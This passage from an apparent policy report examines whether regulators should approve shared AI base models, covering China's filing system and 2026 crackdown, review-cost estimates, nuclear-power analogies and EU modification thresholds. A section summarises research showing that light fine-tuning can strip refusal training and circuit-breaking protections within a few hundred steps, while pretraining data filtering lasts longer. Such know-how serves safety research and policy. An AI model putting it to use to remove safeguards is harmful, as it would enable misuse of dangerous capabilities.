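Registrations have grown faster than filings, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October 2026. Builders may be choosing filed models to avoid the longer review, as the system's design would encourage. An enforcement campaign that began in April may also have pushed existing applications to register. The totals can't separate these two effects.

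Filings still outnumber registrations, though the opposite should be true if a few approved base models supported a large market of simple applications. One reason is that filings count services, not distinct base models. Two firms that fine-tune the same open-weight model and offer the results to the public would each need a filing. The list also includes AI services that run on phones, and Merits & Tree reports that seven of these, including Apple's and Samsung's, completed filing in July 2026. The number of filings, more than 1,200, is therefore a poor guide to how many base models Chinese services depend on.

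Beijing officials said at a press conference in February that the average filing time had fallen to two months, after the city began offering applicants one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then. It may well be faster than other places because it has the most practice. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts its share of the country's filed models at 30%. For registration, Sabio tells firms to allow between several weeks and several months, including preparation, and notes that no national deadline binds the local offices.

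A two-month wait is tolerable for a bank adding a chatbot, but it could matter a lot to a start-up whose competitors release new models several times a year. The average also leaves out firms that gave up or never applied. The rising totals leave them out too, so they can't show how many start-ups the procedure deterred.

Each entry means only that a service completed a procedure at a particular time, so the totals are not evidence of safety. To find out whether the procedure made services safer, researchers would need to compare some measure of harm between filed and unfiled services, or in the same services before and after review, but the official notices contain only names, numbers and totals.

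### Government offices as customers

The idea of an approved list has survived in stronger form inside the Chinese state. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission published advice for public bodies, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. Under this advice, government departments should adopt only filed models with a proven record on the market for common tasks such as answering citizens' questions or drafting documents. This is close to the abandoned clause, except that it applies to the government's own choice of models.

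The guidelines let departments train models on their own data for more specialised work, such as supporting law enforcement or predicting market risks. A general model is least likely to be good enough for this work, and mistakes in it could be among the most damaging.

The guidelines also limit who may run a model. Provinces may set up central computing facilities and models for the governments below them. Prefectures, the next level down, follow their province's requirements. Counties and smaller units should "in principle" use the models and computing resources of the level above instead of building their own. The two agencies want to avoid wasted money, "model silos" and the security risks of a fragmented system. A county office that ran its own large model would have few specialists to secure and update it.

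A province that followed this advice closely would come close to having one common base model for its local governments. The guidelines do not name that model or explain how to choose it, and provinces could choose differently. They also suggest comparing several models' answers as one way to catch errors in services for the public, which would be difficult for a county with access to only one model.

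A government can impose such rules more easily on its own offices than on private firms, because it pays for the systems and a county government has no competitors to overtake it while it waits for a better model. The guidelines are still only advisory. Their text describes them as a "basic reference", and the advice to counties allows exceptions.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against what it calls disorder in AI applications. The first targets included failure to complete filing or registration, weak safety filters, deliberate corruption of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the results of the first phase on 6 July in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Officials had acted against more than 26,000 accounts and more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps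 and agents. They had also removed over six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets.

At the end of June the two official lists together contained 1,586 entries, so the authorities acted against roughly nine times as many products as had ever completed either procedure. But the 14,000 products include every type of violation, and Xinhua does not report how many lacked a filing or registration. A filed service with missing labels would count, and so might each of many small agents on a single platform. The comparison therefore doesn't show that most Chinese AI services ignored the rules.

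App stores now do some of the checking. According to Xinhua, Huawei added a specific review of filing and labelling to its store during the first phase. This resembles the duty that McKernon and colleagues would place on users of frontier models, but a few stores can check many thousands of apps. A developer that cannot show the required number may lose access to a large share of phone users without an official inspection. The check would miss websites, which don't go through app stores.

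The second phase concentrated on content, targeting false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by 2 September officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their requirements for app developers and rechecked apps already in their stores.

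Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven types of violation, with examples including absurd AI remakes of classic novels, fake disaster footage, and platforms whose AI characters produced sexual material. None involves an unfiled base model. Operators that refused to correct their products faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The campaign shows that Chinese authorities can act against AI products on a large scale, but most of the actions they have described were against online content.

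### What the rules leave out

The review has a similar emphasis. The final standard lists 31 safety risks, including inciting subversion, promoting ethnic hatred, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. Two of them, grossly inaccurate content and content that fails to help the user, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. A plausible but wrong drug dose might not count as grossly inaccurate, because the standard defines inaccuracy as a gross conflict with common scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion.

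TC260 considered more extreme dangers in its 2024 technical document. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no threshold for any of these abilities. The final standard omits this passage, and none of the 31 risks mentions these abilities.

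The review also has limited relevance to frontier development because filing and registration apply only when a company offers a service to the public. Sabio notes that internal research and tools for a company's own staff generally fall outside the system, so these rules don't check a laboratory's internal use of a frontier model. A general AI law might change this, and Merits & Tree reports that China's economic planning agency promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on one.

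## What could regulators and developers gain from standardisation?

In China, registering an application is easier than filing one because officials have already examined the underlying model. The case for approved base models and components is largely that examiners do the hardest work once, and everyone who builds on the approved part benefits. How much anyone gains depends on how much work remains for each product.

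### One deep review and many light ones

Suppose a full review of a product, including its underlying model, costs E, and a light check on a product built on an already reviewed model costs d. Reviewing N products separately costs N × E. If they all use the same base model, the cost falls to E + N × d.

China had 598 registered applications at the end of June 2026. If a full review (E) costs $1 million and a light check (d) costs $50,000, reviewing every application from scratch would cost $598 million. One shared review plus a light check of each application would cost about $31 million. Both prices are illustrative and don't reflect actual Chinese review costs.

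Light checks make up 97% of the shared bill, so the result depends far more on d than on E. Spending ten times as much on the base model would add only $9 million to the total. But if builders fine-tuned the model and the light check had to repeat many safety tests as a result, d could easily rise tenfold, which would eliminate half the saving.

| Base models in use | Light check costs | Separate reviews | Shared reviews |
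|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $598 million | $31 million |
| 20 | $50,000 | $598 million | $50 million |
| 1 | $500,000 | $598 million | $300 million |
| 20 | $500,000 | $598 million | $319 million |

The 598 applications are also the easy cases, because they leave the model unchanged. Another 988 services had gone through full filing. If each of those needed its own $1 million review, reviewing all 1,586 would cost about $1.02 billion with sharing and $1.59 billion without it. The saving would fall from 95% for the 598 applications alone to 36% for the whole set.

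Few prices for a full review of a frontier model have been published, but the budgets of other safety regulators give a sense of scale. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's nuclear regulator had around 700 staff and an annual budget of £90 million in 2023, and its aviation regulator had over 1,000 staff and £140 million. An AI regulator the size of the nuclear one would have about one employee per product if it reviewed 598 products, or 23 per model if it reviewed 30 base models. One person could do little more than read the developer's paperwork, while a team of 23 could spend weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, fine-tune it to see what an attacker could make it do, and go through the training records.

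The main benefit is probably more thorough review rather than money saved. No government was going to pay for 598 full reviews, so in practice the alternative to a shared review is superficial reviews or none. The cost of a shared review also looks modest compared with the cost of training. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million each, so a $1 million review would have added less than 1%.

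Aviation already works this way. The FAA certifies a type of aircraft in depth, then checks that each aircraft matches the approved type. *Certified Safe* calls the process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, however, a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people. Type certification only partly explains the low number of deaths before then, because safety also depends on crews, maintenance and air traffic control.

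### Relying on someone else's review

Small firms might gain the most. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that expensive compliance could reduce the number of developers and favour large companies. A $1 million review might well cost more than the health firm in the hospital example earns in a year, but the firm could perhaps afford a $50,000 check. The firm also can't pay to examine a rented model's training data or internal test results. A public examiner with legal powers could examine them, so a shared review would give the firm assurance it couldn't otherwise get.

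Approval of a model gives assurance only about what the examiners tested. If they tested its medical answers only in English, the approval is of little use to a hospital whose patients write in Polish.

The developer of the base model would also save effort, since it could answer one thorough set of questions instead of a different questionnaire from every large customer. McKernon and colleagues propose reducing the work further by letting developers group related models into families and keep full entries only for each family's most capable model on each measure.

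A shared record also makes defects easier to trace. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to send out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last one. Today the FDA keeps a database of unique identifiers to track medical devices throughout their use. If builders had to name the base model and version in every AI product, an authority that learned of a flaw could warn every affected builder the same day.

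Firms could also report faults in their products to the authority. Suppose a fault in a base model causes one dangerous answer in every 100,000 conversations, and each firm's hospital assistant handles 20,000 conversations a year. A single firm would see the fault about once every five years and might dismiss it as a fluke. If fifty firms used the same model and reported every case, the authority would see about ten a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that both base-model developers and the firms that build on their models disclose incidents, including near misses.

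If builders rent a shared model, the provider can respond to a warning about a defect by correcting the model for everyone at once. If they downloaded the weights, each firm has to install the corrected version itself, and some won't. Sharing a model also spreads its defects to the firms that build on it, as has happened with shared reactor and aircraft designs.

### Getting to know one model

If a base model stayed in use for years, researchers would have time to learn how it works inside. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, and many of its findings apply to only one set of weights. For example, the internal pattern that appears when one model refuses a dangerous request may differ in a separately trained model, so researchers would have to search for it again. If thousands of products shared a model, each finding about it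 would be relevant to all of them.

Open research models already support this kind of accumulation. Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training, so researchers can see when a model acquires an ability or memorises a passage. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with their training data and code, so other groups can look for the source of a behaviour in the data. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a large collection of sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Training such a collection takes a lot of computing power, but university groups can use this one for free.

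These projects are good evidence that shared models make research cheaper, but weaker evidence about certification, because the models are much less capable than frontier ones and most of the research addresses scientific questions, not whether a product is safe to sell. Researchers also chose these models freely, because they were open and well documented. A government might therefore get much of the same benefit by paying for good reference models, without requiring any company to build on them. Knowledge about a particular model also goes out of date quickly. DeepMind made the original Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2, and a new generation of models needs new ones, although the training methods carry over.

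Standardisation could also leave regulators with fewer training runs to watch, because builders with access to a good approved model would have less reason to train their own. *Certified Safe* gives the already small number of frontier models as a reason to think approval could work. With five to ten American frontier firms each completing one or two frontier runs a year, a regulator would have to follow five to twenty. An approved list for builders would barely change that number, and a joint project like Brundage's would reduce it only if companies gave up their own runs to take part.

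### Evidence from nuclear power

Nuclear power is a useful test of standardisation because France and the United States built similar reactors in very different ways. Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* describes how France built 58 highly standardised reactors from the early 1970s onwards, drawing on proven American designs. A single utility, EDF, managed all the construction, whereas the United States had many utilities, several construction managers and a wider range of designs.

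Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, analysed 128 projects in the two countries, counting each pair of French reactors as one. They estimated cost and construction time together, since delays raise costs but a utility may also pay more to finish sooner. They estimated that when a firm that manages construction built a second reactor of the same model, it cost 12.4% less than the first. This figure may slightly overstate the saving, because it rests on their estimate that a 1% increase in such a firm's experience with a model lowers cost by about 0.124%. If a second reactor doubles that experience, the saving is about 8%.

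Experience lowered costs significantly only when the same firm built the same model again. A firm gained no significant saving from its work on other models or from other firms' work on the same model. Experience with other models was associated with longer construction times.

Building fewer designs at once also lowered costs, because each reactor took less time to finish. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's main model, a project that took 10% longer cost about a fifth more. They suggest that safety authorities license and monitor plants more slowly when they have to assess many different designs. This is close to the argument for reviewing a few AI models in depth, though they measured construction time, not how regulators spent their time.

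Standard designs also seem to have helped with operation. Lester and McCabe (1993) found that French plants performed better because their designs were standardised and many sites had several reactors, while American plants performed considerably worse because they used several types of reactor and had few multi-reactor sites.

But standardisation didn't stop reactor costs in France from more than doubling between 1980 and 2000. American costs rose almost fourteenfold between a cheap reactor finished in 1972 and a very expensive one finished in 1989. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that costs were higher when a country had more nuclear patents, and they think this is because innovation in the industry mostly aimed at safety. France also had an advantage unrelated to design, because reactors cost less when the utility managed construction itself, as EDF always did.

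China did better still. Its nuclear construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2025) in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*. They attribute most of the fall to domestic suppliers, who made some parts for half the price of imports. China coordinated reactor designs nationally and expanded between 2005 and 2010 with about 30 reactors of two domestic types, but most of the fall in costs had happened by then. Standardisation may have helped keep costs down during the expansion, but it is unlikely to explain the original drop.

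Stable rules may matter as much as standard designs. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites an estimate by Eash-Gates and colleagues that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Part of this came from design changes the regulator ordered during construction. An AI authority could raise developers' costs in a similar way if it approved a base model and then kept changing the conditions while firms were building on it.

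The general evidence is also narrower than it looks. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that the best-known cost studies focus on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s, and cover less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

American design certification is the closest nuclear equivalent to approving a base model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a reactor design independently of any site, and a utility that later uses it doesn't have to reargue the safety questions that certification settled. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used a certified design, yet they opened years late and billions of dollars over budget. Certification couldn't ensure that the project had experienced builders or reliable suppliers.

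The lessons about building costs matter least for AI, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Faster review of familiar designs and shared operating experience are more relevant. The finding that experience stays within firms may also be relevant. If this holds for AI, a company that has learned to deploy a base model safely may pass on little of that skill to others that use it, and each new builder would still need a proper check.

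### The risk of choosing too early

David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, analysed a trade-off that recurs in the evidence on nuclear power. An industry that standardises early gets better at building its chosen design sooner, because it builds it repeatedly, but it also stops trying other designs and may miss a better one.

In *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, Rothwell (2001) applied this reasoning to China, where vendors from four countries were supplying reactors at four sites, partly because of financing constraints. Rothwell argued that this seemingly wasteful variety could be "optimal experimentation" if China later settled on a single design and made a deliberate effort to learn from the differences, perhaps by operating the plants for a while before choosing.

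Choi (1994), in *Standardization and Experimentation*, modelled a similar trade-off mathematically. Two users choose between two incompatible technologies over two periods. Both technologies have the same expected value, μ, and users discover a technology's true value only after someone has used it. Whenever both users have the same technology, each gains a benefit, θ, from compatibility. Switching technologies has a cost, s.

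A simplified version shows what is at stake. Suppose that an early standard binds both users for both periods, and that users who experiment always agree on the winner afterwards. With an early standard, each user expects μ + θ in each period. With experimentation, they give up θ in the first period, but in the second they both use the better technology, whose expected value is M. One of them has to switch, which costs s/2 per user on average. If they value both periods equally, experimenting is worthwhile when

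M − μ − s/2 > θ

For example, let θ be 10 and s be 4. If each technology is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80, independently of the other, then μ is 60 and M is 70. The left side is 8, so the users should standardise at once. If the possible values are 20 and 100, M rises to 80 and the left side to 18, so they should experiment. The less users know about their options, the more they can lose by standardising early. Choi also shows that experiments become more attractive when the two values are less correlated, because an experiment is then more likely to reveal a large difference between them.

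In Choi's full model, users who try different technologies may fail to agree on one afterwards. Suppose technology A turns out to be better than B by an amount g. The user of B would gain g + θ by switching, but ignores the θ that the other user would also gain. If the switching cost s lies between g + θ and g + 2θ, the user of B does not switch, even though switching would benefit the pair as a whole. Users anticipate this, so they standardise too often at the start. An authority might therefore do more good by helping builders converge on a base model after a period of competition than by choosing one at the outset.

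AI differs from both cases because its designs change quickly. Rothwell could recommend several years of operation before choosing a design because a reactor runs for decades. If an AI model stays current for six months and approval takes two months, as filing in Beijing did on average, builders can use a model that is both approved and current for only four months. By the time the authority has worked out which model is best, builders may already want its successor.

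Approval can also make switching more expensive. Each time the health firm moves to a better base model, it has to repeat its own tests and pay for another light check. These costs are part of s in Choi's model. If they are high enough, the firm will stay with an older model even when a newer one is safer.

Approving several base models would preserve some competition but cost more than approving one. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, describes the same dilemma in energy policy. Concentrating investment on one variant may bring costs down faster, while spreading it over several reduces the risk of backing the wrong technology but slows learning about each. In the cost example, moving from one approved base model to twenty added $19 million to a bill of $31 million. That seems a fairly low price for keeping alternatives available,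 provided that the light checks do not become more demanding.

The argument for early standards is stronger for components that change slowly. Through ten generations of models, hospitals could keep the same formats for incident reports, model identifiers and activity logs, and the same rules for how an assistant requests a patient's records. Agreeing on these would make defects easier to trace and reviews easier to compare, while leaving developers free to change the model.

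## Does approving a base model limit what can be built from it?

A shared review of a base model is most useful if its findings still hold after other firms have changed the model. But later training can remove the safeguards the examiners relied on. It can also add dangerous abilities they never saw, though there may be limits to what it can add. Some protections last much longer than others, and the most durable one described below comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

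### Where a model's abilities come from

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If this only makes the model use its existing skills more reliably, examiners could in principle find those skills in the base model. But if it teaches the model new skills, a review of the base model can't show what models built from it will be able to do.

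Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly brings out what the base model can already do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and gave each one many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

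pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Whether a base model scores higher than its reinforcement-trained version can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. The trained model is likely to score higher with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base model will very likely solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

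| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks a question only once, but the base model can solve more of the test if it gets enough tries.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they used three Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms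 gave similar results. Distillation was an exception, because it could give a model kinds of reasoning that its base lacked.

A model given many attempts may succeed on pass@k by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result, and they are even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

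Other researchers dispute how general the finding is. A few weeks later, a team at Nvidia published ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. The team reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on problems organised into a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

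Yue and colleagues apply their conclusion only to current methods, and suggest that more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. The models they tested were also small by frontier standards. The study is good evidence about what a modest amount of reinforcement learning did to open models in 2025, but weak evidence for a fixed limit on what a frontier developer could get from a base model today.

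Even if there is such a ceiling, it may not reassure an authority much. Pass@k gives full credit for one success in 128 attempts, but that success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A hospital with 128 different answers about a drug dose is no better off, because it has no answer key like the one for a mathematics test.

Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task in about 0.5% of attempts, but at 99% per step it will complete about 61%. Examiners who gave the first model twenty tries would most likely see it fail every time. A developer could then train that model to be more reliable, without teaching it any new kind of step, so that it usually succeeds.

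Where answers can be checked automatically, examiners could therefore give a base model thousands of attempts instead of a few, and treat rare successes as a warning of what later training might make routine. They could also fine-tune the model themselves, as *Certified Safe* recommends in some cases. Neither method would set a firm upper limit on what the model could be trained to do, especially if ProRL is right.

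### Would freezing the base model slow the frontier?

A government that wanted to slow frontier development might forbid new general training runs and let companies work only with existing base models. How much this slowed development would depend on how much progress comes from work done after a base model is trained.

Those stages used to take a very small share of computing power. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train in 2024, of which post-training took only about 5,000, or 0.2%. DeepSeek later used roughly 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the original training total, to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and is much better at mathematics and programming. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much computing power going into reinforcement learning as into general training. Leading developers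 seldom publish this split, so the usual share in late 2026 is uncertain, but it can clearly be far above 0.2%.

Developers can also improve a model without changing its weights, by giving it tools, having it reason for longer, or generating many answers and selecting the best. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques, along with fine-tuning, in a 2023 paper. Most of the techniques improved results on a relevant benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Williams and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that firms can raise a model's capabilities after the original training.

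Using more computing power when a model is run can improve its results. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition with one attempt at each. It solved 93% when OpenAI had it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and used a scoring program to choose among them. These gains are from older models, and current ones may gain more or less, but a ban on new base models would leave all of these techniques available.

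A freeze would also need a careful definition of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large general training run as part of the same model's life. This definition suits the Commission's purpose of keeping the developer responsible for later versions, but it would be a poor basis for a freeze, because a developer could put any amount of reinforcement learning into an old base model without creating a new one.

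Freezing base models would therefore probably slow the frontier somewhat, since companies would lose the gains from larger and better general training. If Yue and colleagues are right, progress from reinforcement learning alone would also level off eventually, but nobody knows at what level of ability. A government that wanted a predictable slowdown would have to limit later training too, and perhaps the computing power companies use to run their models. The approved base model would then be only one part of a scheme that regulated the whole development process.

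### Which safeguards survive modification?

Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further fine-tuning could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps (each a small adjustment to the weights), and sometimes within a few dozen. An organisation that can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

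The damage can also be accidental. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject. The protection quickly stopped working, although the fine-tuning data were ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to that subject. The health firm in the hospital example could cause similar damage by fine-tuning an approved model on harmless clinical conversations.

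O'Brien and colleagues tested whether protection would last longer if the model had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full dataset and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

The filter had one or two steps. First, a simple program checked documents against a list of suspicious terms and passed more than 90% of them without further checks. In the two-step version, a small AI model then checked whether the remaining documents were really about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training, which would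 be no obstacle for a frontier developer.

To avoid creating new dangers, the researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. Language models can often guess the right option in a multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no clear loss of general ability.

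The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge. This is a strong result for an approval scheme because at least one property of a base model can survive the changes an ordinary customer makes.

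O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good material rather than paying for computing power. Earlier researchers spent more than $200,000 building the dataset and tests used in the study, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise. The expense and expertise needed would deter many individuals, but probably not a government.

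Filtered models also still answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods worked better together than alone. But no combination remained effective when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it relevant passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could often find the same information directly, so the model may add little in such cases.

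A larger limitation is that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with anything. An authority could perhaps certify that a model lacks certain knowledge of virology and expect this to remain true after light fine-tuning, but it couldn't expect the same of a finding that the model is honest or refuses to help criminals.

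Some dangerous abilities depend on skills that customers want. The documents most useful for building a pathogen are a small and fairly distinct part of the scientific literature. The ability to break into computers, by contrast, draws on the same programming knowledge that makes a model valuable to software companies. Filtering out enough of this knowledge to reduce the danger would probably ruin the model for those customers.

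The models in the experiment were also much weaker than frontier models and had not been trained as chatbots or agents. A more capable model might work out missing facts from the biology that remains in its data, or relearn them faster. In 2025 several leading developers said they filtered dangerous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it had removed or how well the filter had worked. An authority relying on filtering would need this information, and would probably need to test the model by fine-tuning it.

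The strict filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, so a base model filtered this way may lack knowledge that the hospital needs to treat infectious diseases. A provider that keeps its weights private could address this by letting verified medical customers connect the model to a restricted library. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can connect the model to any library they have.

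### When does a modified model count as new?

If modifications can change both abilities and safeguards, lawmakers have to decide when a change is large enough to need fresh scrutiny. Under China's strict rules, a firm that changes a filed model's weights will probably have to complete a full filing. The European Union's AI Act is far more permissive. It allows general-purpose models onto the market without official approval, but gives each model's *provider*, usually its developer, continuing duties. The health firm therefore needs to know whether its changes make it a provider too.

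All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, although some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, must also test those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission proposed that modifiers become providers if their change makes a significant difference to how general, capable or risky the model is. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is that the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

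Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is then

(1/3) × 3 × 10^25 = 10^25 operations

That much fine-tuning would take about 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed, or nearly eight months on 1,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $11 million.

The health firm would come nowhere near it. Suppose this model has 400 billion parameters, and the firm trains it three times over on 20,000 clinical conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The guidelines estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token:

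6 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^7) ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 operations

This is about 1/70,000 of the threshold. The firm would need about four trillion tokens to cross it, far more text than any hospital has.

Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original developer used. If they can't find out or estimate it, the European Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

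| Original training | Threshold if the modifier knows this figure | Threshold if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25, systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26, systemic risk | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A company that trains a new model with more than 10^25 operations is presumed by law to have created a systemic risk, but the last row shows that a company modifying a very large model could use almost ten times as many without crossing the indicative threshold. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data requires more operations on a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. This is fair to modifiers, but it lets those who start with the most powerful models use the most computation before they cross the threshold.

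A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modifier must notify the European Commission and meet all the duties for such models, including risk assessment. The reasoning is that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change, which implies that it should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

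### Does computing power track the risk of a change?

The evidence on safeguards makes that implication doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest fine-tuning used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training. That is less than 0.06% of the original computing power, and the one-third threshold is about 600 times higher. Many protections fail after a few hundred training steps, so a firm could remove them with even less computing power. DeepSeek's work on R1 took about 5% of V3's chip-hours, yet it changed the model's abilities so much that most users would call the result a different model.

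Connecting a model to tools such as a search engine or a laboratory robot is a more extreme case, because it takes no training. Judging a change by the computing power it uses can also overstate the risk. To teach a model several more European languages, a company might use a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This would make the model more useful in hospitals in Poland or Greece but perhaps hardly more dangerous.

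A chain of small changes can also add up to a large one without any firm crossing the one-third threshold. For example, if four firms modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original computing power, they use 80% in total. Laufer and colleagues' family tree of an IBM model has five generations, which shows that such chains exist, although most links in them involve far less computing power than in this example.

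The European Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and that few current modifications may meet the criterion, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could decide that a modification that used little computing power had still changed a model's risks significantly and made the modifier a provider. But this flexibility makes the rule less predictable, because a small firm can calculate the computing power it used much more easily than it can prove that its changes were insignificant.

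Under the guidelines, a change by the original developer never creates a new model, however large the change, but the developer must keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code agree to repeat their full risk assessment if the reasons for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed substantially or is about to. These triggers concern risk directly and would suit modified models better than a compute threshold would, but they depend heavily on the developer's judgement.

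### The rules after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July, delayed some important obligations, eased requirements for certain businesses and banned some further practices. The delays mainly concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in regulated products.

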